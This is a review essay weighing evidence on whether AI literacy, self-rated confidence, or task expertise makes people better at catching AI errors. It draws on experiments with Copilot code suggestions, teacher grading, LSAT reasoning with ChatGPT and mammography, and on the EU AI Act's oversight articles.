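Researchers who compare "AI experts" with other people may therefore be comparing graduates with non-graduates, or heavy users with light ones. Unless they also test what each group knows, they can't attribute a difference in oversight quality to expertise, and finding no difference is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter.

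## The case that knowing about AI makes better overseers

The argument for AI literacy is that people oversee AI systems better when they understand how those systems fail. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. When it lacks a fact, it usually still produces something that looks like one, such as a plausible reference or figure. A person who knows this will expect certain kinds of mistake, be less impressed by a fluent answer, and have some idea of when to check, while someone who thinks of the model as a very well-read colleague has less reason to be wary.

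### How the knowledge is supposed to help

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, built an experiment around a limitation of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Copilot can read what a programmer has written but not a data file the programmer has kept private. If the task is to delete the incomplete rows from a table of job adverts, Copilot can suggest the right command but has to guess the column names. In the experiment's registered protocol, the good version of the code names five columns. The bad version adds "Location", "Industry" and "Sector", which are sensible guesses for a table of jobs, but the code will fail if the file lacks any of them.

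A programmer who understands what Copilot could and could not see knows to check every name that comes from the unseen file, and she has no special reason to doubt the command itself. This is the best version of the argument, because she can use her knowledge to decide which part of the output to doubt, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not help her do that.

Some people don't check AI output because they misunderstand how AI works. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. One respondent never checked because AI tools answer from data that already exist on the web, and another trusted the system because it had access to the whole internet. Both were mistaken about how far this makes the output reliable, since a model can misreport a source it has read. Others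 checked only when something looked wrong. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 11% said they checked output that looked suspicious or absurd or that contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the errors are hard to spot. It would probably not have caught the invented column names.

Knowledge of AI should also help people after it makes an error. Leffrang and colleagues draw on correspondence bias, the tendency to explain others' behavior by their character or ability and overlook their situation. People can show this bias toward AI because they don't know its situation, expected too much of it, or never correct their first impression. For example, a programmer who doesn't know that Copilot couldn't access a file may conclude that it is bad at programming and ignore its next suggestion, even if that one is right. A better-informed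 colleague would attribute the mistake to missing information and keep using the tool. On this account, AI literacy reduces under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

Literacy might also change how much people's trust in AI leads them to rely on it. *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) treats literacy as something that could strengthen or weaken this link among students. For example, two students might trust a chatbot equally, but only the less literate one would stop reading its answers critically.

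If the argument is right, people with more AI literacy should reject more wrong output without rejecting more right output. Their sensitivity (d′) should be higher, but their response criterion (c) could be the same as other people's. If they were only warier, they would reject more output of both kinds, so c would be lower and d′ would be unchanged.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on the same idea. It defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and the harm it can cause. Three of its articles matter for oversight.

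Article 4 is the broadest. In its 2024 wording, organisations that develop AI systems (providers) or use them (deployers) must do what they can to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy. The level needed depends on what the staff already know, the context in which they use the system and the people it affects. This duty began to apply on 2 February 2025.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training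 and authority" and to give them support. Recital 91, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy.

The legislators did not treat literacy as sufficient. Authority and support are closer to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and no course on AI can provide them. But the recital does make literacy part of an overseer's competence, and none of the three articles requires an employer to check whether literate staff catch more errors.

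In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing companies' direct duty under Article 4 to ensure AI literacy, as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission and the member states would instead encourage companies to build it. The package would also postpone the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. Under the 2024 text, these rules would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The proposal allowed a delay until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An organisation that wants to know its present duties therefore needs the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version.

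The Commission complained that Article 4 burdened businesses, particularly small ones, not that literacy fails to improve oversight. Its proposal kept the requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained.

Articles 4 and 14 call for rather different knowledge. An employer can meet Article 4 with a general course, while Article 14 concerns the limits of one particular system, which is the kind of knowledge that helps with the invented column names. Teaching people that AI makes mistakes may add little, since 70% of people in Kelley and colleagues' survey already said that generative AI does so at least sometimes. If literacy distinguishes good overseers from bad ones, it probably does so through more specific knowledge.

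### Programmers and bad advice

Leffrang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the argument. They submitted their hypotheses and planned analysis to the journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The journal accepted the plan on 16 January 2025, according to its *Registered Reports* page. The plan called for at least 550 American programmers. The final sample was 542, according to a summary of the paper in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a page by the AI consulting company OwnYourAI.

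In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, each programmer worked through three short Python tasks from an undergraduate course. For each task, they wrote their own code, saw Copilot's code, and could then revise their own. They then learned what share of hidden tests each version had passed, and earned a bonus for every answer that passed them all. Copilot's code was good in the first and third tasks. In the second, half the programmers received good code and half received code with invented column names.

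The team measured AI literacy with a scale that Weber and colleagues published in 2023. Its developers designed it as an objective test, so the study should avoid the problem that self-ratings are only weakly linked to knowledge. The outcome was the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between a programmer's original code and Copilot's that the programmer closed. A programmer who ignored the suggestion scores 0 and one who adopted all of it scores 1.

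In their abstract, Leffrang and colleagues report that AI-literate programmers took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". Taking less bad advice is what we would expect if AI literacy improved oversight, but these programmers also made less use of good code, which is a problem for that view. The researchers call this "beneficial and detrimental mistrust".

OwnYourAI gives effect sizes, but they are second-hand and need checking against the paper. By its account, bad advice lowered the weight that programmers gave to Copilot's code by 5.6% in the task where it appeared, and each additional standard deviation of AI literacy lowered it by 3.5%. If both figures are percentage points on the same scale, programmers one standard deviation above the average in literacy differed from those one standard deviation below it by about 7 points, slightly more than the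 difference between good and bad code. The summary has no usable figure for how much further literacy lowered the weight when the code was bad, which is the most important quantity.

The abstract does report that, on the next task, programmers who had just seen bad code gave 9.4% less weight to the good code that followed. After learning of the mistake, they apparently reacted more strongly to a good suggestion than they had to the mistake itself. The protocol predicted that AI-literate programmers would be quicker to accept good advice again after a bad experience. The abstract does not list this among the findings, although it is the part of the argument that distinguishes understanding AI from being suspicious of it.

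Even if AI literacy had a larger effect on programmers' acceptance of bad advice than of good advice, that would not settle whether AI-literate programmers were better at telling the two apart. This table uses invented figures and counts each suggestion only as accepted or rejected.

| | Wrong output rejected | Right output rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less literate group | 30% | 10% | about 0.75 | about 0.90 |
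| More literate group | 49% | 22% | about 0.75 | about 0.40 |

The more literate group takes less advice, especially bad advice, rejecting 19 percentage points more of the wrong output and 12 points more of the right output. Yet both groups have the same sensitivity, meaning they are equally able to tell wrong output from right. The more literate group only objects more readily, and the effect looks larger on wrong output because of the shape of the normal curve. Leffrang and colleagues' result could therefore come from better judgement, greater wariness, or both.

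Greater wariness can still be worth having. If one output in five is wrong, the more literate group would catch about 4 more errors in every 100 outputs and reject about 10 more correct ones. That is a net benefit if a missed error does more than about two and a half times the harm of a needless rejection. Simply telling people to be careful would be easier than teaching them about AI, but it may not work. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an account by the German research centre TRR 318 of experiments by Peters and Scharlau, reports that calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance with faulty advice and tended to make it worse.

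Weight of advice may understate the benefit of AI literacy. A programmer who copied Copilot's code but deleted the three invented columns would have caught the error and submitted a correct answer. She would still have a high weight of advice, because her code would be very close to Copilot's. A colleague who distrusted the suggestion and kept his own faulty code would have a low one. Whether the final code worked is a better measure of oversight, and the protocol includes an analysis of this as a check on the main results.

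The programmers' comments fit the proposed mechanism better than the numbers do. OwnYourAI reports that programmers with more AI literacy tended to say that Copilot had not known the variable names, while those with less blamed its poor grasp of programming. Under the protocol, however, participants explain the error at the end, when they already know that the code failed. Overseers have to find errors themselves, which is harder than explaining one that someone has pointed out.

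### Evidence from checking, use and familiarity

Lau and colleagues' (2026) 13-item Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale measures how inclined people say they are to verify what AI tells them, to find out how models work and where they fail, and to reflect on the possible consequences of relying on AI. In a fact-checking task that used ChatGPT, people with higher scores judged more accurately whether claims were true, and they checked more often and in more ways. This result is closer to oversight than Jin and colleagues' result for GLAT, which did not involve catching errors.

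But the scale measures a disposition to check more than knowledge. A conscientious person may check everything without knowing how a language model works, and would still score well on the verification items and probably on the task too. To show that knowledge matters, a study would need to compare people who check equally often but know different amounts about AI. If the better-informed people still caught more errors, it would presumably be because they chose better places to check.

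*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) supports the claim that AI-literate people are harder to impress. Across several studies, people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. They did not think it more capable or more ethical than other people did, but they were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require a human. This is evidence about attitudes, but a person can be willing to use AI without accepting its mistakes. Someone who avoids AI misses its good advice along with its bad advice, as some of the AI-literate programmers seem to have done.

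Clinicians show a similar pattern. Jacobs and colleagues (2021), cited in the *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* protocol, found that clinicians who called themselves unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely to choose treatments in line with its recommendations. Whether these clinicians were worse overseers depends on how often the recommendations they followed were wrong.

Kelley and colleagues compared people who said they were very familiar with generative AI with people who were not, allowing for differences in use, excitement, concern and perceived usefulness. The very familiar group had 2.64 times the odds of saying that it makes mistakes often or very often, but also 2.34 times the odds of placing high trust in its results. This looks less like general wariness. A person who knows which answers to check can expect plenty of errors and still find the tool dependable, which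 is roughly what the argument for literacy predicts.

People rated their own familiarity, so their answers may reflect confidence or enthusiasm rather than knowledge. The estimate for trust is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.04 to 5.24, and nobody tested whether the familiar respondents could tell a mistake from a correct answer.

AI literacy may be related to how students use AI rather than how much they use it. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, sorted 382 undergraduates into strategic, instrumental, dialogic and dependent users. AI literacy was associated with the type of reliance, while students' beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI were associated with its extent. If so, counting how often people use AI would miss the effect of literacy. However, only about 17 students (4.5%) were dependent users,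 which is very few for working out what sets them apart. The study also relies on self-reported writing habits, so it does not show that strategic users catch more errors.

Hossain adds a warning about outcome measures. Strategic users scored lowest on the study's measures of success, but those measures were based on what students had achieved with AI's help, so students who deliberately did more of the work themselves were bound to score lower. The weight of advice has a related weakness as a measure of good judgement, because it shows how much advice someone took, not whether they were right to take it.

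Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, also measured AI literacy, by asking 121 people to rate themselves on eight items. They don't report how these ratings related to people's choices, so the study is not evidence for or against the argument. It could not have measured error detection anyway, because participants chose between AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas with no correct answer, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation.

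### Whether literacy works through vigilance

Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, recorded both how vigilant people were and what mistakes they made. They asked 462 working adults which country in each of six pairs had the larger population. After each answer, an AI message always recommended the other country, so the advice was wrong whenever the person had been right. Half the participants saw a neutral message, and the other half saw a warmer one that acknowledged their point of view and called their first answer understandable. The researchers defined harmful over-reliance as giving up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

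After the six decisions, people rated their own AI literacy on three items, as well as how often they verify AI output and how readily they suspend their own critical judgement. A one-standard-deviation increase in literacy was associated with 0.330 of a standard deviation more verification and 0.324 less suspension of judgement. Literacy's association with harmful over-reliance was much weaker. With measures of trust and vigilance held constant, the coefficient was −0.048, which chance could easily explain (p = .41). Mizrak and colleagues write that the association "became nonsignificant" when they added these variables, which implies that more literate people made fewer harmful switches when the variables were left out of the analysis.

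It would be easy to conclude that literacy makes no difference, but the adjusted figure does not show this. Suppose that literacy helps by making people more vigilant. Comparing people who are equally vigilant then removes the very thing through which literacy works. In a simple linear model,

total association = direct association + (literacy to vigilance × vigilance to over-reliance)

The −0.048 is the direct part. Suppose, for illustration, that one standard deviation more verification went with 0.20 of a standard deviation less harmful over-reliance. The path through verification would then be 0.330 × −0.20, or −0.066, which is larger than the direct part. An employer choosing overseers wants the total, because she does not care whether a literate employee avoids errors by checking more or in some other way. The adjusted figure measures only whether literacy helps apart from vigilance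 and trust.

So the result is compatible with the argument, but the study offers little evidence that literacy prevents errors through vigilance. People rated their vigilance only after making their decisions, and some may have based their ratings on how they had just behaved. They also rated their own literacy and verification in the same questionnaire, so the link of 0.330 may largely be between how literate people think they are and how much they think they verify.

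AI knowledge could also help very little with this task, because knowing how a language model produces text does not help anyone remember which country has more people. With the neutral message, participants kept their first answer about 76% of the time when the advice was wrong and about 74% of the time when it was right. Scored like Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, that is a d′ of roughly 0.07, compared with roughly 0.19 for the warmer message. Because almost nobody could detect the errors, the experiment is poorly suited to identifying who detects them best.

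The study by Mizrak and colleagues is a better test of whether AI-literate people are less easily impressed. The warmer message contained no extra evidence about population, yet it raised harmful switching from 24.2% to 32.3% of opportunities and helpful switching from 26.3% to 39.4%. A person who understands that an AI system's manner is no evidence of its accuracy should have been less affected. Mizrak and colleagues ran five tests of whether AI literacy changed the relationships in their model, and none was statistically significant. They found no reliable sign that people who rated themselves as literate were less swayed by warmth, though the study was not designed to detect such differences and could have missed a modest one.

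## The case that knowing about AI breeds deference or false confidence

The opposing view is that people who know more about AI can be worse at overseeing it. On this view, AI literacy may include useful facts, but familiarity also makes a system seem more competent than it is, and a little knowledge raises people's confidence faster than their accuracy.

Take an accountant who uses a chatbot every day. She remembers the errors she noticed, but the ones she missed look to her like correct answers, so each month of use makes the chatbot seem more reliable than it is. She then takes a course on how language models go wrong, and comes away feeling that she would recognise a false answer at a glance. Both changes give her less reason to check. The chance she sees of an error still being there is

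p = r × (1 − s)

where r is how often she thinks the chatbot is wrong and s is how likely she thinks she is to spot an error without checking. Suppose that a missed error costs 50 times as much as a check, so that checking pays whenever p is above 2%. If she starts out believing that r is 10% and s is 50%, p is 5% and she checks. If she later believes that r is 5% and s is 80%, p is 1% and she stops. If the chatbot and her eye are really no better than before, more errors will now get past her.

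### A wrong grade from a colleague or an algorithm

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests deference directly in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with its five answers marked correct or incorrect, along with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers, whose student had four correct answers and should have received an 8, and too lenient for the rest, whose student had one correct answer and should have received a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

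Each teacher then gave their own grade. The outcome, the "grading fairness gap", is the distance between that grade and the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3.

| Suggested grade | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

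When the grade was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 22% relative to the average gap under the colleague label, after adjusting for factors such as teachers' age, education, subject and county. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. Teachers corrected 54% of the error when they thought a colleague had made it and 47% when they thought an AI had.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou's explanation for why the label matters only for harsh grades is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". Teachers rated the colleague or AI on five qualities, and Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. That estimate is hard to reconcile with another of their results, which weakens it as evidence for the familiarity mechanism. On average, teachers rated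 the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the grade was harsh. If the label lowered perceived ability, ability could explain the label's effect only if teachers made larger corrections to graders they thought more able, which is the reverse of deference. Adjusting for teachers' backgrounds might resolve the conflict. Teachers also gave the ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

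### Which teachers deferred

Before the experiment, teachers rated their own technological literacy on a scale from −5 to 5. Among those with high ratings, the AI label widened the gap on harsh grades by 0.486 points, while among the rest the effect was close to zero. The effect was also larger among teachers under 51 (0.463) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442). These groups may largely overlap, so it is hard to know which characteristic matters.

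Teachers rated their own technological literacy, which is different from AI literacy. A teacher who is good with spreadsheets and classroom software could give herself a 5 without knowing anything about how an AI grader works. The median rating was 4, so some teachers in the lower half may also have thought well of their skills. Goulas and colleagues asked how often teachers used generative AI, and 48% said at least weekly, but they asked this after the grading task and did not use the answers in their subgroup comparisons.

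The difference between the subgroups is also uncertain. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when it is about the same size in both. Goulas and colleagues say that the intervals overlap for some comparisons and recommend caution.

Even if the difference is real, it doesn't follow that the technologically confident teachers graded less accurately. The label effect is a comparison within a group, between teachers who saw the AI label and teachers who saw the colleague label. These invented figures would produce nearly the published pattern:

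| Self-rated technological literacy | Gap, colleague label | Gap, AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.10 | 1.59 | 0.49 |
| Lower | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.00 |

In this example, the confident teachers come closer to the fair grade under both labels. Their label effect is large because they are particularly good at correcting colleagues. The article reports label effects for subgroups but not average gaps, so its results can't distinguish this possibility from real carelessness about AI. Goulas and colleagues have deposited the anonymised data, so anyone could compute the four averages. Until someone does, the university's statement that technologically confident teachers were "the least likely to challenge" a harsh AI grade goes further than the published effects support.

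The experiment also tests teachers' willingness to correct a grade better than it tests their ability to notice an error. The list of right and wrong answers made the fair grade easy to work out, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had probably not missed anything difficult. Because every suggested grade was wrong, the experiment has no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate d′ and c.

### Faith in numbers

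Comparing people with and without an AI background can help test whether deference comes only from ignorance. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024; "XAI" means explainable AI) compared how these two groups perceived explanations from AI systems. Some explanations gave a reason in words, some used words but gave no reason, and some were only numbers. The numbers were Q-values, an AI agent's estimates of how well each available action would turn out.

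People with and without an AI background both placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which uses the experiment as a case study, those with the background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking even when they couldn't fully make sense of them. Those without it took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the agent was intelligent. Both groups also used the explanations in ways the designers had not intended, according to He's (2021) summary of an earlier version.

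The AI specialists' mistake is the more worrying one in an overseer because it came from something they had learned. Some agents do use Q-values to choose actions, but a list of Q-values doesn't tell a person whether the chosen action is a good one, and a badly trained agent will produce numbers that look just as precise. Ehsan and colleagues measured perceptions and did not count how many wrong actions each group accepted. Their result is therefore evidence that an AI background doesn't protect people from being impressed by such numbers, but not that it makes them worse at catching errors.

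### Overestimated scores on law-school problems

Evidence for false confidence comes mainly from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025). In the first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a model from May 2024) at least once per problem. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with about 9.5 in a large earlier sample without AI, but they believed they had solved 16.5.

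ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so a person who copied all its answers would have done slightly better than the average participant. Participants thought it would have solved 17 or 18. Much of their confidence in their own scores may therefore have been confidence in ChatGPT. About 59% described their approach in ways the researchers classed as high trust, typically pasting in the question and accepting the answer without further inquiry.

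Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with SNAIL, the 31-item self-report scale, which participants filled in after the problems. In a second study, they repeated the procedure with 245 people and promised them a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. Each cell below gives the correlation in the first study and then the second. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a correlation of up to about .13 in either direction.

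| SNAIL subscale | Overestimate of own score | Actual score | How well confidence separated right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | .21, .20 | −.06, −.04 | −.10, −.21 |
| Critical appraisal | .10, .14 | .06, .08 | .03, −.12 |
| Practical application | .05, .09 | .06, .12 | .05, −.15 |

The evidence that AI-literate people judge themselves less accurately comes mostly from self-ratings of technical understanding. People who rated their technical understanding one standard deviation higher overestimated their scores by an additional 0.7 or 0.8 problems out of 20, a small effect that appeared in both studies. Critical appraisal, the part of SNAIL closest to oversight, had a weaker link to overestimation, which was only just distinguishable from chance in the second study.

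A rival explanation has little to do with AI. People who think well of themselves in general will rate both their technical understanding and their own score highly, so the two ratings will correlate even if knowledge of AI has no effect. This is a serious possibility because self-rated and tested literacy are almost unrelated. The 207 people in the second study who worked without AI would have made a useful comparison, but Fernandes and colleagues did not give them SNAIL. Their results do show that overestimation doesn't depend on AI, since they solved 9.7 problems and thought they had solved 13.6, an error about as large as that of the people with ChatGPT.

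### Misjudging a score and missing an error

Overestimating one's own score is also a different failure from missing an AI error. Suppose one reviewer catches 15 of 20 errors and believes she caught 18, while another catches 10 and believes he caught 10. She is the better overseer even though he judges his own performance more accurately, so the gap between believed and actual scores doesn't show who catches more errors. Her overconfidence could still do damage if it leads her to turn down a second opinion or take on more cases than she can check properly.

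Self-reported technical understanding had almost no correlation with people's actual scores, which are closer to what an overseer's employer cares about. Getting the right final answer takes two skills, replacing ChatGPT's wrong answers and leaving its right ones alone, and Fernandes and colleagues did not score these separately.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to oversight. After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. The researchers then calculated the chance that a person's confidence was higher for a randomly picked right answer than for a randomly picked wrong one. The average was 62%, where guessing would give 50% (a d′ of roughly 0.4 under the standard signal detection model). An overseer who used her confidence to decide which answers to check again would therefore often recheck right answers and leave wrong ones unchecked.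 In the second study, people with more self-rated technical understanding did worse on this measure, which is modest support for the view that knowledge breeds false confidence. In the first study, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Part of the link may also come from the slider, since someone who is very sure of every answer has little room at the top of the scale to rate one above another.

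### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Writers on AI literacy often explain this kind of result with the Dunning–Kruger effect, which Kruger and Dunning described in 1999. People who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did, while people who do well overestimate less or even underestimate. Some psychologists think much of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because people with very low scores have little room to underestimate them, and random error in the guesses pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle.

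Fernandes and colleagues modelled the pattern directly. In simplified form, their model is

estimated share correct = Φ[(θ + b) ÷ σ]

where θ is the person's skill, b is a bias shared by the whole group, and σ is noise in people's knowledge of their own skill. The function Φ reverses the z used earlier and turns a standard normal score back into a share. If σ is 1, bias shifts everyone in the same direction. If σ is well above 1, estimates bunch together, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones less so, or too low.

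In the first study, σ was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 for people with ChatGPT. With the bias estimated for each group (0.23 and 0.45), the model gives:

| Share really correct | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 44% | 48% |
| 84% | 76% | 92% |

Without AI, weak performers overestimate their scores and strong performers underestimate theirs, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. With ChatGPT, both groups overestimate. The second study had a similar result, with σ at 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have made people's scores more alike, leaving smaller differences in skill to produce the pattern.

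This result concerns skill at logic problems. A Dunning–Kruger effect for AI knowledge would mean that the people who know least about AI overestimate their knowledge of it most. Fernandes and colleagues did not show this, which would require testing people's AI knowledge and comparing the results with their own estimates. They found that people who claim more technical understanding of AI overestimate their scores on the logic problems more, which is almost the opposite of a warning about beginners.

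### The automation bias curve

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, apply the idea more directly to AI knowledge. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about the right amount. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

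Horowitz and Kahn combined familiarity with AI, experience of it and knowledge of it into an index from 0 to 1. Knowledge counted for a fifth of the index, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. Among people who received AI advice, the predicted rate of switching answers was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

The curve is less secure at its upper end than these figures suggest. Horowitz and Kahn estimated the log-odds of switching as a quadratic in the index, B:

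change in log-odds = 1.289B − 1.547B²

This peaks where B is 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so most of them were on the rising part. The 16% matches a score of 1, but the highest score reported was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%. That is still a fall from 25%, but it depends on relatively few people. The unadjusted averages peak much earlier, at around 0.2. So even if modest knowledge is the danger point, it is unclear how much knowledge counts as modest.

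Horowitz and Kahn also counted every switch, including those in which the AI corrected a mistake, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Their appendix offers some support for the other side. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that fixed an error rather than caused one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, measured responses to wrong advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people of about the same age from the original survey, on the same task. After adjustment, the cadets had an 8% chance of following wrong AI advice on the easier pictures, compared with 18% for the public. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly reweighted version of the index, and the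 public averaged 0.25.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets were further along the curve, towards good calibration. But 0.41 is almost exactly where the original fitted curve peaks, so that curve predicts more switching among the cadets than among the public. Reweighting the index may have moved the peak. The cadets also differed in other ways, including military training and much better scores in the practice rounds (77% against 52%). AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for attending West Point. But that analysis included only a linear term, which could miss a rise followed by a fall.

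### Whether a curve reconciles the evidence

The two views could be reconciled if oversight is worst among people with modest knowledge of AI, so that learning more first harms oversight and then improves it. The programmers who took less of Copilot's advice the more they knew about AI would be past the worst point, and the technologically confident Greek teachers would not yet have reached it.

Some of the evidence for AI literacy doesn't fit Horowitz and Kahn's curve, on which the least knowledgeable people should be among the most reluctant to rely on AI. The less AI-literate people in Tully, Longoni and Appel's studies and the clinicians unfamiliar with AI in Jacobs and colleagues' study were the more receptive ones. A defender could reply that these people knew a little rather than nothing. But without a common scale of AI knowledge, the curve rules out very little, because the same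 kind of reply could explain any result. If reliance rises with knowledge, the sample can be placed to the left of the peak; if it falls, to the right; if it does neither, on both sides.

A simpler possibility is that confidence makes people defer to AI while knowledge makes them wary of it. The teachers and the law-school participants rated their own skills, while the programmers took a test. Self-ratings and test scores barely correlate, so both effects could occur in the same population. But this explanation doesn't fit all the findings either. Horowitz and Kahn found a similar curve using their quiz alone, although the curve is crude because the quiz had only two questions and very few people scored at the top. In Mizrak and colleagues' population quiz, people who rated themselves as AI-literate did not make more harmful switches.

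An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people a demanding test of AI knowledge and a self-rating scale, then having them review a mix of right and wrong AI output. If the curve is right, then even among people who rate themselves alike, those with middling test scores should need the most convincing before they object, and so have the highest c. If confidence is the cause, c should rise with self-ratings at every level of tested knowledge.

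## The case that knowledge of the task matters more

On this view, good oversight depends mainly on task expertise. To recognise a wrong answer, a person needs some independent idea of the right one, and knowledge of AI doesn't supply it. The hospital engineer who trained the bleed detector knows a great deal about AI, but can't tell when a particular answer is wrong because she can't read the scans.

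### An answer of one's own

Suppose a reviewer works out her own answer to a yes-or-no question, compares it with the AI's, and objects whenever they differ. She is right with probability a, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is wrong, she objects if her own answer is right, so H = a. When the AI is right, she objects if her own answer is wrong, so FA = 1 − a. Her sensitivity is therefore

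d′ = z(a) − z(1 − a) = 2z(a)

The formula for d′ uses how often she is right and does not include what she knows about AI. If she is right half the time, d′ is zero. It is about 1.05 if she is right 70% of the time and about 2.56 at 90%.

The formula doesn't settle whether she should act on her disagreement. If the AI is right with probability q, then the chance that the AI is the one at fault when the two disagree is

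a(1 − q) ÷ [a(1 − q) + q(1 − a)]

This is above one half only if a is greater than q. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time, checking an AI that is right 90% of the time, will be right in only about 31% of their disagreements. If she overrides the AI every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. To judge how readily to object, she also needs to know how reliable the AI is on the kind of case she is reviewing. That is a kind of AI knowledge, but it concerns one system's record, and a general course would not teach it.

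The model also assumes that she forms her answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Some experimenters enforce this. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people solved logic problems before and after seeing the AI's advice, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. But at work, an overseer often sees the AI's output first.

People can find some errors without knowing the answer, which is the best objection to the argument. A programmer can run the code, and a reader can look up a reference to see whether it exists. The programmers in Leffrang and colleagues' study would have known to check the column names if they had known what information Copilot lacked, but they would still have needed the real names to correct them. Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that a doctor can easily check a marked region of an image by looking at it,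 but that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If tasks do differ in this way, task expertise matters most where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, though it stops helping when the problem is beyond the expert too.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard reporting system for breast images. Each mammogram appeared with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

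The last two columns of the table below give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published averages. A correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as an error caught, and an incorrect rating despite a right suggestion counts as a false alarm.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 | about 0.84 |
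| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 0.21 | about 0.78 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 0.81 | about 0.52 |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on correct AI output could not have told them apart. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating on five or six of the 12 images, and the inexperienced ones on two or three. The very experienced group also rejected slightly fewer right suggestions than the others did, as one would expect from better judgement rather than a habit of objecting to everything. This pattern is clearer than anything in the studies of AI literacy.

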